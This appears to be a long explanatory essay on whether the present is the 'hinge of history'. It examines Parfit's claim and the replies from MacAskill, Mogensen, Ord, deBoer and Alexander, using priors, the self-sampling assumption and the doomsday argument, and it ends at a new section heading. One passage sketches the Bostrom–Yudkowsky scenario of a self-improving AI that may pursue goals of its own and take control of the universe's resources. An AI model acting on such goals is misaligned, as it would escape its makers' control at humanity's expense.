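# Is the present the most important time in history? Possible futures, self-importance and the rival claim of the nuclear era

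## The claim that our own time is the most important in history

Many philosophers, forecasters and technology writers believe that the present is the most important time in human history. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called such a time the "hinge of history", and the belief that humanity is passing through it now is the hinge claim. Its defenders mostly point to possible future events, such as the arrival of machines far more intelligent than any person, or human extinction, perhaps through new weapons or diseases. They argue that what people do in the coming decades or centuries may determine which future follows. Critics reply that any one period is very unlikely to be the most important, that the belief flatters the people who hold it, and that the decades after 1945, when humans first gained the means to destroy civilisation, have a stronger claim to that status.

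In September 2024 the American essayist Freddie deBoer argued in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that you are very unlikely to live in the most important period of human existence, because a life is so short compared with the whole span of the species. He was criticising the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had been warning that artificial intelligence would soon transform human life. DeBoer took his title from cosmology, where the Copernican principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. He proposed that commentators should likewise assume they do not live in a particularly important period unless they have extraordinary evidence that they do. He accepted that special times can occur, but he was almost certain that people looking back in 25, 50 or 500 years would not see the early twenty-first century as a turning point.

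DeBoer's list of habitual offenders included Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander replied the same month in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He concluded that a person's chance of living through an apocalypse, or a technological revolution as large as agriculture or industry, is too high to dismiss, because such events are not spread evenly over time. He also argued that the prior (the probability one gives a claim before considering some piece of evidence) matters less than deBoer supposed. In his example, the prior that a given baby is born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%. If the baby could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward, the posterior (the probability after considering that evidence) would be close to certainty.

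DeBoer could accept the example, since his rule allows for evidence. The two men disagree about how low the prior is and whether anything visible in 2024 is evidence comparable to the Hollywood sign.

### Parfit's statements of the claim

Parfit made the claim at least three times over about thirty years, and it grew stronger. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important, "since the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He used this as a premise and did not defend it.

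Parfit did give an argument for how much would be at stake. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* summarises his comparison of peace, a catastrophe that kills almost everyone, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Far more people die in the step from peace to the first catastrophe than in the step from the first to the second. Parfit nevertheless thought the second step was the far greater loss, because it also prevents every later generation from existing, and most of the people who could ever live have not been born yet.

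The phrase itself came later, when Parfit (2011) wrote in *On What Matters* that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed so fast, and that humans would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, he wrote, it would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

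In a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015, Parfit made a still stronger claim. He now thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and the present might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, not just of humanity. The third volume of *On What Matters* (Parfit, 2017), published the year he died, is calmer in tone. In it he wrote that what now matters most is how humanity responds to risks to its survival, some of which it is creating.

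The fullest critique of the claim comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, admirer of Parfit and founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). MacAskill posted a first version online in 2019, which drew more than a hundred comments, according to History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?* (2020), and then turned it into a chapter for a book in Parfit's honour. In that chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill observes that Parfit "simply asserts" the claim in his written work while discussing other topics. The only argument MacAskill could find is in the Oxford talk, where Parfit said that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet (he thought nuclear war probably could not), and that the danger will pass once people have spread to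 other worlds. This is a reason to call the single-planet period dangerous, but it falls well short of showing that the danger peaks in the next few centuries.

### The time of perils and value lock-in

So the argument for the claim has to come from elsewhere, and MacAskill finds two worldviews that could supply it. Both rest on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Civilisation could last for billions of years, so on this view nearly all the value at stake lies in the future, and a period's importance depends on how much it affects the amount of that value that is realised.

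One worldview starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined a story that might repeat itself on many planets, in which intelligent life evolves, discovers the laws of nature and gains unprecedented powers to save and to kill. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and pass safely through this "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought that the Earth was now in its own time of perils, taking "now" to mean the few centuries centred on the year in which his reader opened the book. For the first time a species could wipe itself out and, also for the first time, could travel to other planets, which would put it beyond the reach of a single disaster.

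Sagan was a critic of human self-importance, but he called this the only one of our "self-congratulatory chauvinisms" that seems to hold up. He calculated that somebody dropped at random into the Earth's history would have less than 1 chance in 10 million of landing in such a moment. DeBoer takes this kind of improbability as grounds for doubt, whereas Sagan took it as a measure of how unusual the moment is, because he thought the dates of the relevant inventions had already settled the matter.

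For a time of perils to make the present important, the danger has to be temporary. As a hypothetical example, if humanity faces a 10% risk of destruction in every century, it will survive nine more centuries on average (0.9 divided by 0.1), and halving the risk in the present century alone raises that average to nine and a half. If instead the 10% risk applies only to the present century, and a million safe centuries follow if humanity survives it, halving the risk adds 50,000 centuries on average. Today's danger is the same in both cases, but reducing it is worth 100,000 times as much in the second. MacAskill adds two further conditions. If the risk will be higher later, those later times may matter more than the present. And if nobody can do anything about the risk, knowing that we live in a time of perils is of historical interest but doesn't help us decide how to act.

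The other worldview is value lock-in, the idea that some technology will let the people (or machines) then in power fix their values for the rest of the future. MacAskill associates it mainly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In their scenario, somebody builds a machine that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within days or weeks it may be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It could then do as it liked with the resources of the accessible universe. Everything afterwards would depend on whether its builders had managed to give it human values or had left it to follow goals of its own.

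Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, holds a looser version of this view. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he distinguishes the most important century for humanity from the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. In the first, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, either because civilisation ends or because something else takes over. The second also requires lock-in, in which stable civilisations with fixed values spread across the galaxy for billions of years. If this century produces AI that can do the work of advancing science and technology, Karnofsky roughly estimates at least a 50% chance that it is the most important century for humanity and at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

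On either worldview, the importance of the present depends on a future that may never come. This is easiest to see with lock-in, because the present is not a hinge if nobody ever builds the machine or if the values it fixes wear away. The time of perils looks more solid because nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, which is also why the nuclear era is such a strong rival candidate. Yet the weapons alone do not establish Parfit's conclusion. If an unstoppable disaster were certain to kill everyone in 2200, a war that killed everyone in 2050 would still be a horror, but humanity would lose 150 years rather than a billion. The case for calling our century the most important ever would then mostly collapse.

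### Scale of change, danger and leverage

So far "important" has not been defined. Andreas Mogensen (2022) ends *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, by saying that the debate first needs greater conceptual clarity. Three ideas in particular get confused with one another.

One measure of a period's importance is the scale of change, or how much the conditions of human life change during it. Parfit had this in mind when he remarked on how fast things had changed over the last two centuries. DeBoer uses the same measure when he argues that electrification, sanitation, germ theory, flight and the other advances of roughly 1830 to 1970 changed human life far more than the iPhone has.

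One way to measure a period's importance is by its danger, meaning how likely it is that humanity's future is destroyed in that period. According to Mogensen, many people who think the present is uniquely important think so because of this danger.

Leverage is the expected good that one unit of resources can do if spent directly at a given time. Expected good is a kind of expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is worth ten lives in expectation. The definition is MacAskill's, though he calls the quantity "influentialness", having found other people's term, "hingeyness", too unserious. He chose this definition to help decide whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it and pass it on. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200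 years, so spending today needs a strong justification. One possible justification is that today's opportunities are exceptionally good. The definition leaves out investment because earlier people would otherwise nearly always have more leverage. They could invest their money and leave a larger sum to whoever had the best opportunities.

Leverage depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to talk him out of politics. That person would have had enormous leverage even if they let the chance pass.

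How influential a time is also depends on what people know. Suppose a hunter-gatherer once had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the species but no way of knowing it. MacAskill calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because nobody alive could have turned resources into expected good. If you have a 60% chance of using a unit of money well, and someone in the future will have an 80% chance of using it equally well, the money is expected to do a third more good when spent later. The present could therefore be the most pivotal time in history and still be a poor time to spend, if people later will know more about how to use the money.

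Mogensen finds the definition less clear than it looks. MacAskill says that the probabilities in "expected good" are ours, not those of the people whose time we are judging. But by our probabilities the hunter-gatherer could have done immense good, so the hunter-gatherer's ignorance should not count against that time. Mogensen describes a way to fix this, which is to ask how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to determine what they would have chosen and ours to judge the result. This gives the verdict MacAskill wants on the hunter-gatherer, but it does not clarify the distinction between direct spending and investment, which Mogensen thinks is the more serious problem. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending, and it is hard to see why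 the two should be classified differently.

The claim MacAskill tests also differs from Parfit's in a more basic way. On MacAskill's version, people alive today rank near the very top for influence among all people, past and future, and the total number of people is "truly astronomical", which assumes that humanity survives. As Mogensen points out, anyone who knew this version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit's hinge of history is the time when survival is in doubt. MacAskill acknowledges that he may not be testing Parfit's claim. He also narrows the period from the next few centuries, which Parfit spoke of, to the present generation, because an altruist who expects the best opportunities to come in a hundred years has reason to save.

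### Most important ever, so far, or unusually important

"The most important time ever" is a claim about all of history, including the future. "The most important time so far" compares the present only with the past, so many successive periods can earn that description. In Karnofsky's examples, the first bacteria might have claimed to live in the most important five billion years, the first complex animals in the most important eon, and someone in the Scientific Revolution in the most important millennium. A digital person in 2080, for whom ten years might feel like a century, might claim the most important decade. He says they could all be right, partly because each picks a shorter unit than the last. "Unusually important" is a weaker claim still, since any number of periods can be unusually important.

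MacAskill thinks it matters whether the present is the most important time in history or only a very important one, because if some later century offers even better opportunities, altruists should consider saving resources for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario also requires the stronger claim, since a transition that determines everything afterwards would be the most important event ever. After a critic pointed out that nobody can send money a million years ahead, MacAskill conceded that for practical purposes it may be enough to compare the present with the next thousand years or so. It is much easier to believe that the present is the most important time within that period, but he still thinks it unlikely.

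The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of periods by importance. Imagine two periods. In the Mill Century, factories spread, incomes rise tenfold and lifespans double. A virus held in laboratories has a 0.1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. The authorities know about it, and spending a certain sum on locks and inspections would halve the risk. In the Comet Century, people farm as their grandparents did. A comet has a 5% chance of striking the Earth and ending the species, but nobody has a telescope. The best use people know for the same sum is to spend it on granaries, which lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. In both cases, humanity will last another million centuries if it survives the danger.

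| | Mill Century | Comet Century |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of change | Incomes up tenfold, lives twice as long | Almost none |
| Danger | 0.1% | 5% |
| Leverage of the fund | 0.05 points of risk removed: 500 centuries expected | 0.001 points of risk removed: 10 centuries expected |

The Comet Century is fifty times as dangerous as the Mill Century, but the fund does only a fiftieth as much good there. If the comet-watchers had a telescope and a rocket, so that the fund could cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the Comet Century's leverage would rise to 10,000 centuries, exceeding the Mill Century's, even though daily life would hardly change and the comet would be in the same place.

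The writers in this debate can talk past each other in the same way. When deBoer says that technological growth has slowed since about 1970, he is talking about scale of change, and someone who fears an engineered plague could agree with him and still hold the hinge claim. DeBoer also moves between "the most important period" and "a particularly important period", which need very different amounts of evidence. Alexander estimates the chance that the most exciting technological advance "in history thus far" falls within a lifetime. That is a claim about scale of change up to now, and even a high estimate would leave open whether a later age will outdo it. Neither man discusses whether a given sum of money does more good today than it would in a century. MacAskill's case against the hinge claim is about that question, and he could make it in full while agreeing with Parfit that the next few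 centuries are the most dangerous humanity will face.

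## How unlikely it is that one's own time is the most important

DeBoer and MacAskill both argue that history contains a great many periods and people, only a few of which can be the most important. Anyone who knows nothing special about their own place in history should therefore think it very unlikely that they are among those few. But deBoer counts years, while MacAskill counts people, most of whom have not been born yet, and MacAskill's odds are longer by a factor of more than 300 trillion.

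### A hundred years in 300,000

DeBoer takes the human species to be about 250,000 years old and adds 50,000 years of future, for a total of 300,000, which he considers conservative. A long human life lasts about 100 years. He gives its share of the total as 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. His error makes the share ten times too large and so understates his own case. If the species lasts a million years in all, which he thinks it easily could, the share falls to 1 in 10,000.

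The 1 in 3,000 figure is the chance that a single moment, placed at random in those 300,000 years, falls within a given life. DeBoer asks about overlapping with a period, which is more likely because a period has length. A 100-year life overlaps with a period of L years if it begins at any point from 100 years before the period starts until the period ends, so the chance is (100 + L) divided by 300,000. For a period of one century, that is 1 in 1,500. For one of 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, it is about 1 in 30. DeBoer also asks about "a particularly important period", and there may have been several. If history contains thirty such centuries, scattered so that nobody lives through two, the chance of overlapping with one is 2%. So it is very unlikely that a given person lives through a brief and unique turning point, but the looser claims that people often make are much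 less improbable.

The calculation also treats every year alike, although far more people are alive in some years than in others. DeBoer mentions that about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, to correct people who imagine that the share is much larger. A reader replied in the comments that 7% is an enormous share, and that by deBoer's own reasoning the chance that today is special should be about 7%. That is more than 200 times the chance he got by counting years.

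### The self-sampling assumption

MacAskill also counts people, but he includes everyone still to come, which lowers the odds again. He relies on the self-sampling assumption, which Nick Bostrom formulated in 2002. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in a group called your reference class. If m of the n people in that group have some property, your prior for being one of them is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so MacAskill's prior for being one of its 100 funniest is 1 in 54,000. His prior for being among the 1,000 strongest of the United Kingdom's 66.4 million people is 1 in 66,400.

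For the hinge claim, n is the number of people who will live from now on. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. If each century has only a billion people, far fewer than today, that makes 10,000 trillion people. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, and if humanity settles 0.1% of them and each supports that many people, the total comes to a trillion trillion. This leaves out some eight billion other galaxies that MacAskill thinks humans could reach. He takes "among the very most influential people" to mean among the top million. A million divided by a trillion trillion is one in a million trillion, which he compares to the chance of dealing a royal flush from a well-shuffled pack three times in a row.

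He doesn't think the details matter much. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is still 1 in 100 million, about the chance of winning a lottery. He also doesn't think the prior settles the question by itself, since evidence can raise it. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the online post that became his chapter, he put his final probability that this is the most influential century between 0.1% and 1%, and admitted that the range felt made up and unstable.

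### When nobody knows how long humanity will last

As Mogensen noted, MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes that humanity will survive, which Parfit thought was in doubt. Mogensen shows that MacAskill's tiny prior no longer follows if we assume only that the *expected* number of future people is vast. Someone who fears extinction this century can accept this weaker assumption, because even a modest chance of a trillion trillion people makes the expected number enormous.

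Let N be the number of people living now or in the future, counted in millions. Nobody knows what N is. If it turns out to be n, the self-sampling assumption gives you a 1/n chance of being among the million most influential. To find the overall prior, take every possible value of n, multiply 1/n by the probability that N has that value, and add up the results:

Pr(you are among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

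E here stands for expected value, and E(1/N), the average of 1/N, differs from 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average population. Suppose a host tosses a coin to decide whether to invite 10 guests or 10,000, and you are on the list either way. The average number of guests is 5,005, and 1 divided by 5,005 is about 0.02%. But there is a 50% chance that you are one of only 10 guests, and in that case you have a 10% chance of being the one the host admires most. Your overall chance is therefore slightly more than 5%. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller party, which adds only 5 guests to the average.

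Mogensen applies this to humanity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, N is 7,700 and your chance of being among the top million is 1 in 7,700. Multiplying by 10% gives 1 in 77,000, and the possibility of longer futures can only add to it. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

William Kiely had made the same point in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. MacAskill had given civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes an expected million centuries, so he set the prior that ours is the most influential at 1 in a million. Kiely pointed out that if civilisation ends in this century, this century is automatically the most influential of those remaining. The prior therefore cannot be lower than the chance of extinction in this century, which he thought was well above 1 in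 a million. MacAskill's priors also added up to 10,000 instead of 1, because his scenario allowed for as many as 10 billion centuries and each had a 1 in a million chance. Kiely instead averaged over the possible lengths of the future. Assuming a 1% risk of extinction in every century, he found a prior of about 4.65% that the present century is the most influential of those remaining.

MacAskill could try to lower the prior again by counting people who lived in the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that this comparison doesn't help anyone deciding whether to spend money now or pass it on, because nobody can send money to the dead. The comparison is also awkward for MacAskill, who believes that people today have more influence than people at any earlier time.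 He has evidently found good enough reasons to accept that claim despite its low prior.

### Surviving and being decisive

Mogensen's arithmetic is right, but the larger prior comes almost entirely from the possibility that humanity is about to end. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of ending with the present generation and a 90% chance of going on to number a trillion trillion people. The long future then contributes less than one ten-trillionth of the 1 in 77,000 prior. If humanity does end now, being among the top million requires no power over the fate of the galaxy. One in every 7,700 people now alive would qualify, because nobody would come afterwards to outrank them.

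Suppose someone believes that humanity will survive and that people alive today will turn out to have been decisive. If the future holds a trillion trillion people, the prior for that combined belief is still one in a million trillion, as MacAskill said. This was essentially his answer to Kiely. He conceded that he had averaged in the wrong way, but said that anyone trying to shape the long-run future is concerned with the chance of being highly influential in a world with an enormous population. In March 2020, he added a note to the 2019 post saying that he was testing the joint claim that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead.

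Parfit said only that humanity would survive if it acted wisely, but this condition protects his view less than it seems to. Suppose you think that you are one of a million people who now have the power to secure a vast future, and that the group has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, you will have been among the million most influential people in a population of a trillion trillion, and your prior for that can be at most one in a million trillion. Given the 50% chance of success, your prior for having that power at all can be at most two in a million trillion. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to think that the group is almost certain to fail, which Parfit did not think, or reject the rule that produced the prior.

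Kiely replied that MacAskill shouldn't ignore short futures, because some of them may be short only because people failed. If humanity soon fails to overcome a challenge that it could have overcome, the people who failed had as much influence as those who would have succeeded. This is a good reason to care about the worlds in which humanity dies out, but it doesn't make it more likely that people ever had the power to succeed, since the prior for success is as low as before. Mogensen's correction therefore removes MacAskill's reason for dismissing an important century that may also be the last, but it barely weakens the argument against a decisive century followed by a vast future.

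### Ord's prior in favour of early people

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, rejects the rule. In the comments on the 2019 post, he argued that if MacAskill's prior were right, we would have to think it almost impossible that extinction or a permanent lock-in will happen in the next century, because either would give that century a good claim to be the most influential. Ord thought it odd to be so confident of this just by counting. He argued that MacAskill had spread the probability evenly over all of time up to an arbitrary end point, when it should fall as time goes on. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and the earlier either happens, the more later opportunities it removes.

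In Ord's model, such a pivotal event has the same unknown probability of occurring in every century until it happens. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with, then after n centuries without the event, the chance that it comes in the next one is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. Ord prefers a Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and gives 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has been around for roughly 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

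He then measures time by the number of lifetimes that have ended instead of by years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the coming century is about a twentieth as long as all of human history so far. The chance of a pivotal event in it rises to 5% under Laplace's rule and 2.5% under the Jeffreys prior. Ord does not claim that this is the only correct prior, and he compares choosing a prior to choosing axioms. He argues that MacAskill's conclusion depends on the choice. Giving 10% weight to Ord's 2.5% and the rest to MacAskill's approach produces a prior of at least 0.25%.

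In his later chapter MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring and makes four objections to it in a footnote, most of which he had worked out at more length in his replies to Ord:

- **It treats "most influential" unlike other superlatives.** Applied to physical strength, Laplace's rule would have the first human being give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions were to come. Ord answered that he would not use it for strength. He would use it only where an early event rules out later ones, or where nobody has any idea how many people there will be.
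- **It is very sensitive to the reference class.** One can start counting with the first mammals, the first humans, the Industrial Revolution or the first computers, and the answers differ widely. Ord thought that counting lives reduces the problem, since early human populations were so small that it hardly matters when in prehistory one begins. This doesn't help if someone prefers to begin in 1800.
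- **It gives inconsistent probabilities.** A lock-in of utilitarian values, of Kantian values and of fascist values are three different events, none of which has happened. If each gets 5%, then twenty incompatible kinds of lock-in between them use up all the probability there is. Ord agreed that this was a real difficulty. He suggested first judging how long each kind of event might take, and using Laplace's rule only to adjust that estimate as time passes.
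- **It would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past.** Ord conceded this as well. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event was only 1 in 2,001, which he said reflected poorly on his prior.

The last objection is the most serious. If humanity has gone so long without a pivotal event, that is evidence that such events are rarer than Ord's model assumes. When another participant pointed this out, Ord accepted that it could weaken or even cancel his argument about giving his prior some weight alongside MacAskill's.

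MacAskill also noted that he and Ord were discussing different claims. Ord's figure is the chance that a pivotal event happens this century, whereas MacAskill was asking whether he is among the most influential people ever. A lock-in could be on its way without anyone alive being able to affect it. This difference explains another of MacAskill's complaints. If only three people ever live and each applies Laplace's rule, their chances of being the most influential add up to 3/4, although one of them has to be. If the question is instead whether a pivotal event occurs, the total is fine, because the missing quarter is the chance that none occurs in any of the three lives.

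The uniform prior would also have predicted some past events badly. One commenter pointed out that somebody who applied it long ago would have thought it extremely unlikely that humans would reach the Moon within their first million years, or that the first 10,000 years of farming would lead to the modern world. Another replied that Ord's approach does badly on the same examples, since it would have led people to expect these things much sooner. They added that a prior suited to estimating when something first happens may not suit estimating when it peaks. For example, the first year in which somebody is named Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time.

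Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as an influence on his argument, gave two reasons for favouring early periods that do not depend on a particular formula. The first is that as the population grows, a given amount of money or effort becomes a smaller share of the total. If humanity spreads to other galaxies, its population could be billions of times larger than when it first settled the stars, and Shulman thought that no plausible difference in the events of the two eras could make up for that. The second is pre-emption. If extinction or lock-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance that the future is still undecided after 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. At that rate, people living a million years from now will almost certainly come too late to decide anything.

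MacAskill called these considerations really important but didn't think they were enough. Living in a small population gives people no leverage if they don't know how to use it, and they may remain hopeless at influencing the long-run future until they have computers the size of solar systems. Shulman's reasons also don't favour the present in particular. MacAskill thought it quite plausible that someone trying to reduce existential risk could have done much more with the same resources in 1960, when hardly anyone else was working on it, so if being early matters that much, people then may have a better claim than we do.

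By the end of their exchange, MacAskill and Ord agreed that the prior should give earlier people more weight than later ones, but disagreed about how much more. MacAskill thought Ord's prior favoured early people far too heavily. Ord replied that if the prior falls over time at all, neither his own conclusion nor MacAskill's follows from it without further argument.

### The doomsday argument

The self-sampling assumption is better known for its part in the doomsday argument, which concludes from how early we were born that humanity will probably not last long. Suppose the ordinary evidence makes two histories equally likely, a short one in which 200 billion people ever live and a long one in which 200 trillion do. You find that you are roughly the 100 billionth person born. The chance that a random person has exactly your place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion in the short history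 and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. Your place is therefore a thousand times more probable in the short history, which raises that history's probability from 50% to about 99.9%.

Many people find this conclusion hard to believe. One way to avoid it is to add the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more people exist. The long history contains a thousand times as many people as the short one, so before you know when you were born, the assumption makes the long history a thousand times more likely. Learning that you were born early exactly cancels this advantage and returns the probability to 50%.

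MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, and so rejects the doomsday argument, but keeps his low prior. The doomsday argument is about how many people there will be, while his own is about how likely you are to be among the most influential, given that number. In the long history, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 200 million. The self-indication assumption affects how likely the long history is, but not your chances within it. MacAskill refers readers to Mogensen's *Doomsday Rings Twice* (2019) for a detailed explanation.

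The assumption does make a difference when the size of the population is unknown. If you don't yet know when you were born, it multiplies the probability of each possible population by the size of that population. This exactly offsets the smaller chance of being near the top of a larger group, so the result is 1/E(N), the formula that Mogensen showed to be wrong under the self-sampling assumption alone. In the example, this is about 1 in 100 million. Once you take your date of birth into account, the extra weight disappears and the result is again E(1/N), about 1 in 400,000. (This supposes that being born early is not itself a sign of influence, which Ord and Shulman would dispute.) Everyone in this debate knows roughly when they were born, so Mogensen's formula, E(1/N), is right on either assumption.

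Ord's prior is more closely connected to the doomsday argument. He observed that it matches the physicist Richard Gott's version, which gives us an x% chance of being among the first x% of all people who will ever live. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that this brings back the difficulty with Mogensen's larger prior. If a vast future follows us, we are among the very first people, but Gott's reasoning gives only a one in a million chance that we are even in the first millionth. Ord's prior makes high influence fairly likely, but mostly because it makes a short future fairly likely.

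Ord replied that this would still leave plenty of reason to protect the future. On Gott's prior, a future ten times as large is about ten times less likely, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the expected number of people. With no limit on the number of increases, the total is infinite. He admitted that the result might be brittle, since a firm upper limit on the number of people would make the expectation finite and perhaps not very large. Even if the result holds, it shows that a vast future is worth protecting, not that we are likely to get one.

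### The next 1,000 years

Much of this stops mattering if we compare ourselves only with the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. After Greg Lewis raised the point, MacAskill conceded that this narrower comparison may be enough for practical purposes. The restricted hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential of those people, who may number in the billions or hundreds of billions. If there are 100 billion, the prior for being among the top million is 1 in 100,000, which is low but far higher than one in a million trillion.

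The probability rises again if we count periods instead of people. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a forum post responding to MacAskill's chapter, describes a case in which the next 1,000 years contain a single 20-year period when altruists should spend their money instead of saving it. The prior probability that we are in that period is 1 in 50. That is a reason for some scepticism, but ordinary evidence could overcome it.

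These two priors differ by a factor of 2,000 even though they cover the same thousand years. MacAskill's is the chance of being one of a million exceptional individuals, whereas the forum post's is the chance of being alive at the right time, along with perhaps two billion others. MacAskill says that the exact definition of "among the very most influential" matters little. That is true when the population is a trillion trillion, since a prior a few thousand times higher would still be negligible. But over a single millennium, the definition determines whether the claim needs remarkable evidence.

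MacAskill has another objection to the restricted claim, which does not depend on the prior. He accepts that there are good reasons to think the present is unusual, such as humanity's confinement to one planet and its rapid economic growth, but thinks they apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. They may show that people in this millennium have more influence than people in later ones, without showing that we have more than our great-grandchildren. He also warns against being certain that nobody can pass resources on for longer than 1,000 years. A fund that survived that long might own a significant share of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of success could matter a great deal.

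Even a low probability that the present is the crucial time can justify acting now if the probability is unlikely to be as high again for a long time. A commenter on the 2019 post imagined a decade with a prior of 1 in a million of being the crucial one, which evidence had raised to 1%. If nobody expects a probability that high again for another thousand years, altruists should perhaps drop everything else and act, although they will probably turn out to be wrong about the decade. MacAskill agreed that this would follow, but he found it hard to imagine being confident that the chance would be so much lower in each of the next 99 decades. He preferred that some people work on the possibility that the crucial time is now while others save for later.

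## Population, growth and technology as reasons to think the present unusual

The counting argument implies that the present is very unlikely to be the most important time, because it assumes that every year, or every person, is equally likely to be the important one. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that this assumption is right for some events and badly wrong for others. In an argument loosely based on one of Ord's, he first asked what makes an event more likely at one time than at another.

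Asteroids strike regardless of what people are doing, so the chance that the biggest strike in 300,000 years falls within a given century is about 0.03%, as deBoer's method implies. Alexander thinks this is why most people who study existential risk worry little about asteroids in the near future. Great playwrights are more likely to appear when more people are alive. About 7% of all humans ever born are alive now, so there is about a 7% chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them. New weapons and inventions depend on how much technical and economic progress happens in a period. Alexander says common sense suggests that new apocalyptic weapons were more likely to arise in the twentieth century than between 184,500 and 184,400 BC.

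Alexander also checks deBoer's odds against the historical record. The worst nuclear near misses happened within living memory, and so did the sharpest climate shock of at least the past few millennia. (He concedes that a warming about 130,000 years ago was larger, but it took several thousand years.) If such events were equally likely in any century, it would be a strange coincidence for both to happen in the same one.

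### The share of humanity alive today

The usual source for the 7% figure is the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022 and that 6.8% of them were alive that year. The Bureau started with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumed steady growth between a few benchmark dates, and multiplied the population by a birth rate for each period. It assumed 80 births a year per 1,000 people for the whole period before 1 CE, because it put life expectancy at about ten years for most of history.

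Nobody recorded those births, and the total depends heavily on them. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a personal research project, reports finding no scholarly source for a stable population with such short lives. It assumes a life expectancy of 24 years for farming peoples, which roughly halves the birth rate, lowers the total to about 66 billion and raises the share alive today to nearly 13%. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* instead calls 117 billion far too small. The true share could plausibly be half or twice Alexander's figure, but either would be far above the odds that come from counting years. Random Lives estimates that the hunter-gatherers of the Old Stone Age account for 95% of the species' time on Earth but only 5% of its members.

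A life also lasts for decades, so it overlaps with more people than are alive at any one moment. Alexander estimates that this larger group makes up about 10% of everyone ever born, and Population Reference Bureau figures support his estimate. About 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950 and 9.1 billion more were born by 2022. Together they are 10% of everyone born up to then.

Population gives the present a stronger claim to importance than the middle of the twentieth century, since people alive in 1950 were only 2.3% of everyone born by then. But the same table projects that the share will reach 8.1% in 2050, so people then will be able to make Alexander's argument with a slightly higher figure. The share was still below 1% in 1750, so population does distinguish the last two or three centuries from the rest of history, though not our generation from the next.

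Alexander also applies the 7% to the end of the world. If the apocalypse came tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes. That is about the same as the chance of being born in North America, and nobody finds it incredible that they were born there. He admits that this measures how surprised we should be *if* the end comes now, not how likely it is to come. If humanity lasts for millions of years and trillions more people are born, hardly any of them will have lived in the final generation, and the 7% doesn't help us decide which of these futures to expect. He still offers "maybe 7%" as the chance of an apocalypse in a lifetime, though he says he doesn't know how to calculate it. Ord's prior, which also counts lives, would provide a way to calculate it and gives 2.5% to 5% for the coming century, but it has the difficulties that MacAskill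 raised.

### The odds of a third economic revolution

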